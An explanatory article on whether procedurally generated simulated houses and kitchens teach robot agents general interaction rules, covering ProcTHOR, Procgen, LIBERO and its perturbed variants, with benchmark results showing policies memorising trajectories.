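# Procedural scene generation and overfitting in embodied agents: do varied layouts teach general rules of interaction?

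## What scene generation is meant to prevent, and what would count as a general rule

Procedural scene generation automatically produces simulated rooms and houses in which robots and other embodied agents can train. A program samples floor plans, furniture, objects and surfaces from rules or a generative model, and can produce thousands of interiors in the time artists would take to make dozens by hand. Researchers adopted the method because agents trained in a few simulated homes often do well in those homes but badly in others, a failure called overfitting. The agent has learned facts about particular homes, such as that the fridge is to the left of the window. Its designers wanted it to learn general rules, such as that pulling the handle opens a fridge door. Adding more homes makes facts about particular homes less useful, but whether it also teaches the agent how doors work depends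 on what differs between the homes.

### Agents, simulators and scenes

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a real or simulated robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts embodied tasks with passive ones such as labelling photographs. Labelling one photograph has no effect on the next, but an embodied agent's actions affect what it observes later. A robot that turns left sees a different wall, and one that drops a cup may have to work around the broken pieces. The agent's policy is the learned function that turns what it observes into its next action.

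Most of the training happens in simulators because real robots are slow, costly and liable to break things. *AI2-THOR* (2017) describes a widely used simulator. The agent sends a command, such as moving ahead 0.25 metres or rotating 30 degrees, to a game engine, which computes the result and returns camera images. Some agents in AI2-THOR have a simulated arm that must grip a door and swing it. Others issue a single high-level command, Open, which succeeds whenever the object is in view and close enough. An agent that uses Open can learn that fridges open, but it cannot learn that opening one requires pulling the handle.

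A scene is one complete simulated interior. Its layout is its geometry: rooms, doors, and the positions of furniture and objects. Its style is its appearance: colours, materials, textures and lighting. An asset is a single 3D object model, such as a particular fridge, which a generator can place in many scenes. An asset that an agent must handle needs physical properties as well as an appearance. For example, an agent can't open a fridge door unless the model has a joint for it. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties a physics simulator needs: joints with axes and limits, mass, friction, and a collision shape for computing contact.

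Research groups use terms such as "style" differently, which affects how one reads a headline number of scenes. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is a kitchen simulator whose 2,500 training scenes combine 50 layouts, modelled on real American homes, with 50 styles, so it has only 50 training floor plans. Its styles also include the choice of fixtures and appliances, so a new style can bring a different model of fridge. In the narrower sense of style, which covers changes such as repainting the fridge, a different model would count as a change of asset.

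Professional artists modelled AI2-THOR's original 120 rooms by hand. *AI2-THOR* reports that agents trained in these rooms overfitted severely. ProcTHOR was developed in response, and it generated 10,000 houses.

### Overfitting and how to measure it

Suppose a generator defines a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over scenes. The agent trains on $N$ scenes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ sampled from $\mathcal{D}$, and $R(\pi, s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds in scene $s$. The generalisation gap is average success in the training scenes minus expected success in a fresh draw:

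$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, s_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[R(\pi, s)\big]$$

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definition with expected reward instead of success. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error for a reward.) They also warn against judging a policy by the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero simply by failing everywhere.

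Results from RoboCasa365 show why the warning matters in kitchens. Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that builds on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements. It succeeded in 43.0% of trials on single-skill tasks in the training kitchens. A version trained with additional synthetic demonstrations succeeded in 41.9% of trials on the same tasks in ten kitchens with new layouts, appliances and textures. The difference of about one percentage point is only a rough measure of the gap between familiar and new kitchens, because the two versions had different training data. Both versions failed in more than half of these trials.

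Tests on fresh draws from $\mathcal{D}$ cannot reveal reliance on features that the generator gives every scene. If every generated kitchen has red walls, the test kitchens do too, and a policy that relies on red walls shows no gap between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish between tests on new scenes from the same distribution and tests on a different distribution, such as the step from simulation to reality.

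Navigation has its own score. In ObjectNav, the agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar home and must find an instance of a named category, such as a chair. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed grading such episodes by success weighted by path length, or SPL. Over $M$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i \, \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

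where $S_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that always arrives but walks twice the necessary distance scores 0.5. So does one that walks perfectly and arrives half the time.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), which adapts success weighted by path length (SPL) to object search, points out that an agent that crosses 30 metres of house and stops just short of the goal zone gets the same zero as one that never moved. It also advises against comparing SPL between datasets with different path lengths, because the same detour lowers the score less on a longer route. A drop in SPL from small training homes to large test homes can therefore reflect both overfitting and a change in the measure itself. To count as a success, the paper recommends, the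 agent must declare that it has arrived, within about a metre of the object and at a spot from which it could see it. The agent does not have to touch anything, so it can get an excellent ObjectNav score without knowing how a fridge opens.

### Why a few scenes invite memorising

A policy can score perfectly on a few simulated kitchens without learning anything that applies to other kitchens. If a kitchen always responds the same way to the same movements, a sequence that opened the fridge once will open it again. The policy only has to recognise the kitchen, perhaps from the tiles in the first camera image, and replay the movements stored for it.

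Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed mathematically that on a finite set of levels, the policy with the best training score is of this recognise-and-replay kind. They compare it to speed-running, where a player who knows the video game by heart jumps without looking. A player new to the level loses time by slowing down for hazards that may not be there, so caution looks like a defect when a policy is judged only on its training levels.

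Their experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin worth 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent with an unlimited supply of training levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05, so choosing between the two by training score would mean picking the one that does worse on new levels.

Memorising gets harder as $N$ grows, because each extra kitchen adds a sequence to store and must be told apart from all the others. A rule such as "pull the handle" is no harder to store for ten thousand kitchens than for ten. Bertran and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected difference between a policy's value on the training levels and its true value. The bound shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the mutual information between the training set and the policy, which is roughly how much one could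 work out about the training levels by inspecting the policy. It does not give the number of scenes that would be enough in practice, which has to be found by experiment.

### How many levels it took in games

Game levels are very easy to generate, so some early measurements of generalization came from games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game CoinRun, trained agents on sets of 100 or more levels, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They repeated the experiment with randomly generated mazes, in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with the larger of two standard image-processing networks.

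| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, the CoinRun gap is almost 33 points, and it takes several thousand levels to reduce it to one or two points. The mazes require far more levels. The maze game is more like finding a room in an unseen home than CoinRun is, because the agent has to remember where it has been.

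These counts depend on the learner as much as on the game. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, the smaller network solved 90.2% of training levels and 78.4% of new ones. That gap is about 12 points, while the larger network's was fewer than two. A little randomness also doesn't rule out memorising. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting positions and a chance of repeating the previous action often failed to prevent it.

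Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, also counted the training levels agents need in Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, past a certain point, adding training levels also raised the training score, which they attribute to easy levels preparing the agent for hard ones. In another experiment, they trained agents on the same sequence of levels in every episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the order was randomized, showing that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

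Closing the gap between training and test performance shows only that an agent generalizes to levels from the same generator. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), training on generated levels stopped agents from overfitting to fixed levels, but could leave them overfitted to the distribution of generated levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right. Even ten thousand such levels can't show whether agents are seeking the coin or just running right, so later experimenters moved the coin to find out.

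### Opening a fridge: four rules that look alike

The same ambiguity arises with a robot that must open a fridge, which is an actual benchmark task. *$\mu_0$* (2026), a paper on predicting how objects move during interaction, includes OpenFridge among eight RoboCasa365 tasks, with an arm on a mobile base as the robot. Imagine that such a robot has trained in one house, where a white fridge stands just inside a red-walled kitchen. It now opens the fridge every time. At least four rules would produce that record:

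- Drive to stored coordinates.
- Drive to the red-walled room and stop just inside.
- Find something that looks like the known fridge and drive up to it.
- Find a handle and pull it along the arc that the hinge allows.

We assume that a robot following any of the first three rules finishes by replaying one stored arm movement. In the training house, all four rules would look the same to an observer. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one feature and keeps the others the same.

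| Rule | New layout | New style | New fridge shape | New hinge mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coordinates | Fails | Survives | Fails if the handle has moved | Fails |
| Red-walled room | Survives if the fridge keeps its place in that room | Fails | Fails if the handle has moved | Fails |
| Looks like the known fridge | Survives | Survives new walls, may fail on a repainted fridge | Fails | Fails |
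| Handle and arc | Survives | Survives | Survives if the handle is recognisable | Survives a door hung on the other side, fails on a sliding door |

Varying a feature penalises only the rules that depend on it, which limits how much a large number of scenes can prove. If ten thousand layouts all used the same model of fridge, a rule based on stored coordinates would fail, but a rule based on recognising that fridge would still score perfectly. Another ninety thousand layouts would not change this. Rules about the handle call for variety in the fridges, and rules about the door's arc call for variety in the hinges. RoboCasa365 has 20 to 50 models for each category of fixture and appliance.

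If several rules would succeed in all the training scenes, the training score does not show which one the agent has learned. A test can distinguish them only if it varies something that makes them produce different behaviour. It also helps to vary one thing at a time. *$\mu_0$* randomises layout, object instances and starting configuration together between trials. High success under those conditions would be evidence against several shortcuts at once, but a failure could have any of three causes. Kirk and colleagues raise the same problem more generally for benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, and recommend combining it with factors that the experimenter can control.

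The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the term affordance in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal. Affordances depend on the animal, so a branch affords perching to a sparrow but not to a cow. In robotics, an affordance is what an object allows an agent to do with it, such as pull a handle or slide a drawer. *AI2-THOR* mentions work in which an agent learned through interaction that fridges and drawers open, a stove turns on and an apple can be sliced.

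An interaction rule is a learned regularity about how objects respond to action, one that holds across layouts, styles and object instances. It differs from an affordance, which is a fact about the fridge and the robot's body, because a policy may or may not have learned it. A robot could correctly classify a fridge as openable and still push on the door. Of the four candidates, only "handle and arc" is an interaction rule, and it doesn't hold for the sliding door. Rules are general only over some range of variation, so a claim that a policy has learned a general rule is incomplete unless the range is specified.

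### A ladder of tests

The columns of the fridge table, with reality added at the end, give an order in which to test a policy.

1. New layout with known assets. The same fridge stands in another corner or another house, and stored coordinates stop working.
2. New style. The walls, materials and lighting change, and the red-walled room is no longer a guide.
3. New object instance. The fridge is a model absent from training, with its handle somewhere else, though the door still swings on a hinge.
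4. New mechanism. The door hangs on the other side, or slides, or the fridge is a drawer under the counter.
5. Real world. A physical robot faces a physical fridge, with a rubber seal that sticks and a camera that blurs.

Higher rungs rule out more shortcuts, as long as the test keeps the changes from the rungs below, but the rungs are not strictly ordered by difficulty. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by whether they alter the image, the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. Repainting a wall alters only the image, while moving or reshaping the fridge also alters the movement. By this classification, a robot has to adapt less to a new style than to a new layout. A robot that relies on stored coordinates would pass the style test but fail the layout test, so results should be reported separately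 for each rung.

The ladder also separates navigation from manipulation. An ObjectNav agent can be tested on new layouts, new styles and unfamiliar chair models, but not on new mechanisms, because its task ends when it gets within a metre of the object, before it has to handle it.

For real-world tests, researchers should also quantify and report how much exposure the agent had to the test environment beforehand, as Anderson and colleagues ask. A zero-shot test allows no further training on the new benchmark, scene set or robot. Nasiriany and colleagues ran four tasks in a real kitchen, none of which involved opening a fridge, with 20 trials per task. Training on real demonstrations alone gave 61.8% average success, and adding simulated data raised it to 79.8%. This is good evidence that simulated kitchens help a real robot, but it is not a zero-shot result, because both versions had learned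 from 140 demonstrations on the real arm.

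## LIBERO: robot policies that fail when objects are moved

Some of the highest-scoring robot policies of 2025 reached for the place where an object had stood during training, even after researchers had moved it. This resembles the stored-coordinates rule in the fridge example. The evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and two modified versions released in late 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Developers routinely report success rates above 90% on the original LIBERO.

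### A test that repeats the training scenes

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should reuse what it already knows. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes the benchmark's procedural pipeline, which can generate any number of tasks and was used to make 130 standard ones. Policies train on tasks from this fixed list, so their training leaves out the wider variety that the pipeline could produce.

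Developers of VLAs mostly use 40 of the tasks, divided into four suites of ten, which *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes. In the Spatial suite, the robot makes the same kind of movement with the same objects, but their arrangement differs from task to task. The Object suite keeps the arrangement and changes the object. The Goal suite keeps one scene and changes what the robot has to do, and the Long suite consists of longer tasks. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions, which include "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. After training on them, a policy attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

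Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that the test tasks are the training tasks. They describe a task by its instruction, objects, surroundings and goal, together with a probability distribution over starting states. The standard evaluation changes only this distribution. With $p_0$ for training and $p_0'$ for testing,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_0,p_0')\le\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a very small number and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A policy's expected success on the training and test distributions can therefore differ by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the policy has learned. The objects' starting positions shift by amounts that Zhou and colleagues call almost invisible to the human eye. If the ketchup always stands in nearly the same spot, an arm that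 repeats a demonstrated movement will close its gripper around the bottle without having to locate it.

### Which changes hurt most

Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks in five ways. They restyled the objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, replaced the background, or set a different task made up of objects and actions from the training set. They tested the open-source VLA OpenVLA and two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the Object suite for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$.

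| Change | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Restyled objects | 94 | 98 |
| Reworded instruction | 90 | 96 |
| New background | 29 | 73 |
| Moved objects | 0 | 17 |
| Different task | 0 | 1 |

On the Goal suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 38% with moved objects, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ scored zero. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ followed an all-or-nothing pattern across tasks. It still put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of attempts and the bowl in the top drawer in 94%, but it never opened the middle drawer or put the bowl on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. It had done each of these at least 90% of the time before the objects were moved. A policy that was only slightly imprecise about positions would probably lose some success on every task. The mix of near-perfect scores and zeros suggests that a few of the new arrangements happened to suit movements the policy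 had already learned.

*Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* reports a similar pattern for OpenVLA, which succeeded only when the object was at one of the two positions from its training. Even there, its success rate never exceeded 50%, the most one would expect from a policy that picks at random between two stored movements.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four of the models, including OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. The last column shows the average drop in success, in percentage points, across all ten models.

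| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | $\pi_0$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 30 |
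| Instruction wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 23 |

The losses from a new starting pose are striking because every object stays where it was in training. A policy that had stored target coordinates could still steer to them, but one that had stored a sequence of relative movements would end up in the wrong place.

Layout changes appear to reduce success less here than in LIBERO-PRO, partly because the category combines two changes. Fei and colleagues added distracting objects to some scenes and moved the target in others. When they separated the two, extra objects made little difference to $\pi_0$ and several other models, but moving the target lowered success sharply.

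The choice of test scenes also affects LIBERO-Plus scores. According to the supplement to the conference version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), the developers generated 14,000 candidate scenes and removed those that all or most models solved, which left 10,030. This makes the benchmark somewhat harder than a random sample of such changes. The effect seems small, since OpenVLA-OFT's scores on the final set are within six points of those in the table.

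### Blank and scrambled instructions

Both groups found that the policies largely ignore instructions, so high scores on reworded instructions are not evidence that the policies understand language well. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about salad dressing with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still picked up the dressing and put it in the basket. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the dressing's place and kept the original instruction, the arm picked up the soup.

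Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT without any instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but fell significantly on the Long suite. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup from the training task. Success dropped almost to zero, and in the recordings the arm tended to reach for the original target.

When every image was blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies were not simply replaying movements without using images. The results fit the recognise-and-replay policy that Bertran and colleagues described, which needs images only to identify the scene. The fit is imperfect, because three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when only the outside camera was blacked out. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the close-up view from the wrist camera, which shows where the gripper is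 in relation to the object.

### Scores in late 2026

Some newer models have largely overcome the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The best unmodified model in the 2025 tests reached 69.6% overall, while *CogACT2* (2026) reports 94.6% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, including 91.1% with new camera viewpoints and 93.0% with new starting poses. But *RoboSeed* (2026) measured 80.0% for a version of ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants, compared with 96.8% on the original tasks.

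Progress on moved objects has been much slower. The table compares success on the original tasks with success in LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and different-task tests, averaged over the four suites. The figures for X-VLA, OpenWAM-α and CogACT2 come from *CogACT2*, those for PatchWAM from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and those for VPP2 from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). The last row shows a reasoning model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

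| Model | Original tasks | Moved objects | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| PatchWAM | 98.4 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| VPP2 | – | 42 | 48 |
| Reasoning model trained without demonstrations | 74.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

Scores on the original benchmark barely predict how a model will do when objects are moved. X-VLA and CogACT2 are 1.3 points apart on the original tasks but 32 points apart on moved objects, and the model with the lowest original score does best on both of the harder tests.

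Small differences between papers deserve little weight, because papers report different scores even for the same model. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Tang and colleagues, who use the 2025 results, report 20.8% on moved objects and 0.75% on different tasks, while *CogACT2* reports 28.2% and 25.3%.

### Memorised, or merely harder?

A policy that has memorised nothing can still fail when an object is moved. The new position may be harder to reach or to see on camera, or another object may block the gripper. The policy may also locate the object correctly but have had too little training in moving to that position. Several controls help separate these causes.

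One test of whether a policy has memorised a trajectory is to compare the arm's path before and after the change. If the policy has located the object but the reach is difficult, the arm should head towards the new position and miss. Zhou and colleagues found that the paths stayed nearly the same when they moved the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, or removed it. A grasping motion with no object present is the clearest sign of a memorised trajectory, and a difficult reach cannot explain it.

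Another test changes only the instruction and leaves the scene alone. The camera view and the positions are then the same as in training, so neither can be the reason for failure. Tang and colleagues describe LIBERO-PRO's different-task test as working this way, and $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 96.9% to 0.75% on it. This shows that the policy ties its movements to the scene, but not that it can't find a moved object.

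Finding a model that solves the new arrangements would show that they are solvable. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same LIBERO tasks to train a reasoning model that looks at fresh camera images and reasons in text before each movement of the gripper. It lost 16.9 points when objects swapped places, while $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 76.1. If the smaller loss measures how much harder the new arrangements are, difficulty explains less than a quarter of the larger one. This estimate is rough because the two models may struggle with different arrangements. Swapping is also a useful control because each new position already held an object in training, so it was probably in view.

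*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) moved the camera and left the objects in place. At a high level of camera displacement, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the Spatial suite fell from 98.4% to 75.2%. Tests that move objects therefore need a separate control for the camera, because if both move together, the results can't show how much of the drop each caused.

The most direct control would be to train the same policy on demonstrations at the new positions and test it there, because success would show that the policy can handle those positions. The LIBERO-Plus training data cannot be used for this because it leaves out moved targets. Its developers made new demonstrations by replaying old trajectories in altered scenes and keeping the successful ones, and *LIBERO-Plus* explains that the trajectories generated this way for moved targets were too unreliable.

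The case for memorisation is strong for OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, because the unchanged paths and the instruction tests both support it. It is weaker for the 2026 models, because their published scores on moved objects are success rates without a comparison of paths. In some of their failures, the robot may have aimed for the object's new position and missed.

### More demonstrations of the same task

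More training data can help when it varies the features that change in the test. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional trajectories, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose by 37 points under new camera viewpoints, which the added data included, but by less than 9 points under new starting poses for the robot, which the data did not include.

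In *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026), adding demonstrations of a single task produced a very different result. Their system turns scans of real rooms into simulated scenes. They reconstructed a university laboratory, generated demonstrations of an arm putting a toy eggplant in a basket, and fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on different numbers of them. They tested each policy on 200 simulated layouts and in 50 trials on a real arm.

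| Demonstrations | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 28.5 | 48 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 200 | 45.0 | 20 |
| 400 | 38.0 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 57.0 | 22 |
| 4,000 | 63.5 | 12 |

The scenes varied little. The eggplant started somewhere in an area of 42.9 by 9.8 centimetres, facing any direction, and its size varied by up to 10%. The robot's base shifted by up to 2 centimetres and the outside camera tilted by up to 2 degrees. Four thousand demonstrations therefore covered the same narrow range of scenes more densely than forty did.

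Hollis and colleagues suggest that the excess demonstrations caused severe overfitting. If so, the policies trained on larger sets probably overfitted to features of this one simulated laboratory that the real one lacked, much as agents trained in generated game levels can overfit to the generator. Memorisation of individual demonstrations is a less likely explanation. Every policy trained for 20,000 steps, so each demonstration in the set of 40 came up about a hundred times as often as each one in the set of 4,000, and memorisation should have been worst with the smaller set. Success on simulated layouts also generally kept rising while real success fell.

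The number of demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation either. When Hollis and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 demonstrations for each of three objects, it succeeded with the real eggplant in 62% of trials. Further training on 2,000 eggplant demonstrations that varied only the position raised this to 88%. Training with a cucumber and a purple cube may have forced the policy to attend to the object in front of it, but the second stage probably also gave it more training steps. The experiment covers one task, apparently with one training run per setting. Hollis and colleagues also acknowledge that object variants, placement and lighting changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

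## ProcTHOR: training on 10,000 generated houses

The LIBERO policies trained in scenes that barely changed. Researchers studying household navigation had already tried training agents in more and more houses. ProcTHOR, a house generator that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2022, made this easier. Agents trained in 10,000 of its houses became much better at finding objects in most of the unfamiliar homes where researchers tested them. There is much weaker evidence that agents also learn to handle objects by training in such houses.

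### House3D: new colours, new goals, new houses

*Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of varying a simulated house. Its simulator, House3D, contains 45,622 human-designed houses and uses no procedural generation. The houses average about nine rooms each and together use 2,644 object models. Agents can walk through any doorway but cannot pick anything up.

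The agent starts at a random place, is given the name of one of five room types, such as "kitchen", and has 100 steps to find that room. It succeeds if it is inside the right room and keeps a typical object, such as a bed in a bedroom, in view for two steps in a row. The second condition makes it harder to succeed by wandering into the right room.

Wu and colleagues picked 270 suitable houses and split them into a small training set of 20, a large training set of 200 and a test set of 50. Agents trained on colour images of the 20 houses overfitted badly. The more elaborate of two networks with memory did much better than the simpler one in the training houses but worse in the test houses. Wu and colleagues concluded that the agents were using coincidental colour patterns to find their way, like the robot that looks for a red-walled room.

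They tried three remedies. To vary the pixels, they randomly recoloured the objects in the 20 houses to make 180 more with the same floor plans. This improved test performance about as much as giving the agent a mask, an image in which the simulator labels each pixel with its object type. The similarity makes sense, because a mask also removes colour.

Object-level variation, as the paper calls it, adds goals without changing the objects. The agents had to learn to find 15 kinds of object, such as sofas and bathtubs, as well as the five rooms. This reduced overfitting in agents that saw colour images. It helped the more elaborate network less when that network had masks, which already show where the sofa is.

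When networks trained in 200 different houses instead of 20 (scene-level variation), success fell in the training houses and rose in the test houses, and the gap between the two shrank for every network.

The remedies worked best in combination. The top agent, which trained in 200 houses with masks and depth images, found the room in 35.8% of attempts in the test houses, compared with 25.7% for the baseline. Part of that score depends on the simulator's object recognition, which a real robot would not have. The step from 20 to 200 houses changed floor plans, furniture and colours together, so it does not show how much the floor plans contributed.

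### How ProcTHOR builds a house

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) replaced human designers with a sequence of random choices. The sequence starts from a room specification, which arranges the rooms in a tree. In one example, a bedroom and a bathroom form one branch, and a kitchen and a living room form another. Rooms on the same branch must connect directly, and so must the two branches. Each room has a weight that sets its approximate share of the floor area, so a bedroom with weight 3 and a bathroom with weight 2 take up about 60% and 40% of their branch. The specification can also discourage unlikely doors, such as a second door into the bathroom. Deitke and colleagues wrote 16 specifications, for houses with one to ten rooms.

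The next step is the outline of the house. For $n$ rooms, the program usually picks the length and width of a rectangle at random from whole numbers of metres between about $3\sqrt{n}-1.5$ and $3\sqrt{n}+1.5$. With four rooms, the limits are 4.5 and 7.5. It then cuts rectangular pieces out of the corners to make the outline irregular. The number of cuts is

$$n_c = \left\lfloor 10B + \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{n}{2},\, 6\right)$$

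where $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean $n/(n+12)$. A four-room house gets two or three cuts on average and a ten-room house four or five.

A recursive algorithm then divides the interior into one zone per branch, and each zone into rooms. The program enlarges the finished plan by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 to give the agent space to move around the furniture.

Neighbouring rooms connect through a door, an empty door frame or a wide opening. Empty door frames and wide openings occur only between kitchens and living rooms, because few homes have a bathroom that is open to the next room. Walls get one of 40 popular paint colours or one of 122 textures such as brick and tile, and floors get one of 55 materials. In about a third of houses, all the walls match. Each room has a ceiling light, and a simulated sun lights the house under one of 22 skies photographed in Seattle and San Francisco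 at different times of day.

The program places furniture using labels that Deitke and colleagues gave to each type of object. The labels for a fridge, for example, specify how likely it is to appear in each type of room and whether it can stand in a corner, along a wall or in the middle. The program divides the free floor into rectangles, usually picks the largest, and puts in an object that fits. In most rooms it repeats this seven times. Objects along a wall have their backs to it and half a metre of free floor in front, which leaves space to open a fridge. This is useful for interaction, but a policy could come to depend on it because it holds in every generated kitchen.

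ProcTHOR places some furniture in groups, such as a dining table with chairs or a sofa facing a television. It has 18 group templates and fills each place in a template with a randomly chosen model. If two models overlap, it chooses again. It then adds windows, paintings and wall-mounted televisions, followed by small objects on surfaces, such as a knife on a counter. Deitke and colleagues estimated how often each object appears on each surface by counting in hand-made rooms. A random setting for the whole house makes some homes tidy and others cluttered.

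During training, the program can also change the materials of objects at the start of an episode, but only between objects of the same type, so an apple never gets an orange's skin. Laptops may be open or closed, and beds made or unmade. Before accepting a house, the program checks that the agent can reach several spots in every room without moving anything. Generating 10,000 houses took one hour on a workstation with four graphics processors.

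### Billions of layouts, 1,633 objects

Deitke and colleagues estimate that the 16 specifications can produce over 100 billion layouts and that the 18 furniture groups allow about 20 million combinations. The houses all draw on a fixed library of 1,633 models in 108 types, or about 15 per type, and most of the models come from AI2-THOR. For types with more than five models, about two thirds of the models are used for training and the rest for validation and testing. Types with five or fewer use the same models in all three splits. As in the fridge example, generating more houses therefore puts fridges in more places but, past a certain point, adds no new fridge models.

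Two later generators loosen this limit in different ways. Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Infinigen Indoors*, generate the objects as well as the rooms. They wrote 79 small programs that produce ovens, chairs, forks and so on from adjustable parameters. The user describes a good room through constraints, such as keeping space free in front of appliances, and a solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies them. The solver starts from an empty room and keeps proposing random changes, such as adding a chair, turning a table or regenerating a shelf with other dimensions. If $l(s)$ measures how badly arrangement $s$ violates the constraints, the solver accepts a change from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

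$$p(s' \mid s) = \min\left[\exp\left(\frac{l(s)-l(s')}{\tau}\right),\, 1\right]$$

The solver always accepts an improvement. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it escape from mediocre arrangements, but this becomes rare as the "temperature" $\tau$ falls from 0.25 to 0.001. Running 5,000 steps took about 38 minutes per scene. *RoomCraft* (2025), which presents a competing system, also reports that Infinigen Indoors often fails to keep the requested number of furniture items. Raistrick and colleagues tested their scenes on image-processing tasks and did not train an agent, so their results don't show whether an unlimited supply of generated ovens would help a robot open one. Because one program generates all the ovens, they may also all open in the same way.

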